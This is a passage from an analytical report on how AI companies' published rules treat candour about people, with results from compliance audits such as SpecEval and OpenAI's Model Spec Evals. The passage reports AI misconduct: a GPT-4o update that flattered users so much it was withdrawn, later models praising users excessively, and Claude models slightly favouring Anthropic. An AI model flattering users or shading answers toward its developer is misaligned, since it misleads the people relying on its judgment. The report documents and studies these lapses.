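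The argument for candour is that refusing to answer also has drawbacks. A user who asks whether a surgeon has a good record, or whether a supposed expert's theory is sound, may need the answer to make a decision. Answering "opinions differ" when nearly all chemists reject the theory misleads the user as surely as a false statement would. Public figures also have to be open to criticism, and a company could protect the politicians who regulate it by keeping its model silent about them and calling that neutrality.

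Silence can also reveal a verdict. Suppose half of the people users ask about have weak records, and a model declines to comment on 60% of those but on only 10% of the people with strong ones. Among the people it declines to discuss, the share with weak records is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 86%

A user who notices this pattern will correctly take "I'd rather not rate him" as a bad sign, which is unfair to the one in seven who have strong records. A model avoids this only if it decides whether to decline based on the kind of question, not on what its answer would have been.

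The arguments for reticence are therefore strongest for overall verdicts on people with little public record, and weakest for work the user has supplied or the public acts of people in power. A model can criticise a paper it has just read without knowing anything about its author. It can also use sources to assess a minister's housing policy against her stated goals, without judging whether she is a good minister. Neither company makes exactly this distinction, but both sets of rules allow a model to follow it.

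Error and scale also call for different remedies. Better search and more accurate models will reduce error, which will weaken the argument for silence based on it. They won't reduce the influence of one model that answers millions of people, and may increase it, because people will have more reason to rely on its opinion.

### Do models follow the rules?

OpenAI presents the Spec as a target rather than a description of its current models. Constantin reports that in October 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. The best-known lapse is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it, even though the Spec already had a rule against flattery. *SpecEval* (2025) cites this as an example of the gap between what developers promise and what their models do.

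*SpecEval* is an outside audit of 16 models from six developers. It takes more than 100 individual statements from the companies' published rules, generates prompts to test each one, and uses models, including the company's own, to judge whether the replies comply. A company's model should at least satisfy the company's rules when another of its models is the judge, but the audit found gaps in compliance of up to 20%.

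In March 2026, two OpenAI employees, Guo and Wolfe (2026), published the company's own test in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. With the help of models, they wrote 596 short conversations covering 225 specific points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the Spec and a short note on what compliance meant in that case. A reply passed if its median score was 6 or 7.

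| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The rise since GPT-4o is too large to be chance, but it partly reflects OpenAI's revisions to the Spec after it trained the older models. The gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking could be chance, since each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. GPT-5 Thinking also graded its own replies, and models often rate their own output more favourably. Guo and Wolfe checked the grading notes against human labels on sample replies, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't eliminate it.

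They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it comes up. The test also has only 596 prompts for 225 points, fewer than three per point on average, so the results can't show how well a model follows the rule on criticising a user's work, let alone how it treats a named rival. The prompts were simple everyday requests, not attempts to trick the model.

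A question about a person usually involves several rules at once. The reply about Roe should be accurate, admit uncertainty, keep private matters private and avoid flattering Doe. If a model followed each rule 87% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all four only 57% of the time. Real failures probably cluster in the same replies, which would raise that figure, but a model with a high average score could still give many flawed answers about people.

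Studies that weren't designed to test these rules also provide some evidence of whether models follow them. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 sometimes praised users excessively, although Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid flattery. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be as candid about Anthropic as about anything else, yet Finke and Casper found that Claude models slightly favored the company. Both results depend on the researchers' definitions, which don't exactly match the companies' wording.

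Changing a written rule doesn't automatically change a model. On the day OpenAI published its new Spec, it also updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to reduce overly flattering language, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements. The update reached users on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan. The main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same, so for a time two users who pasted in the same CV could get differently worded praise under the same written rule.
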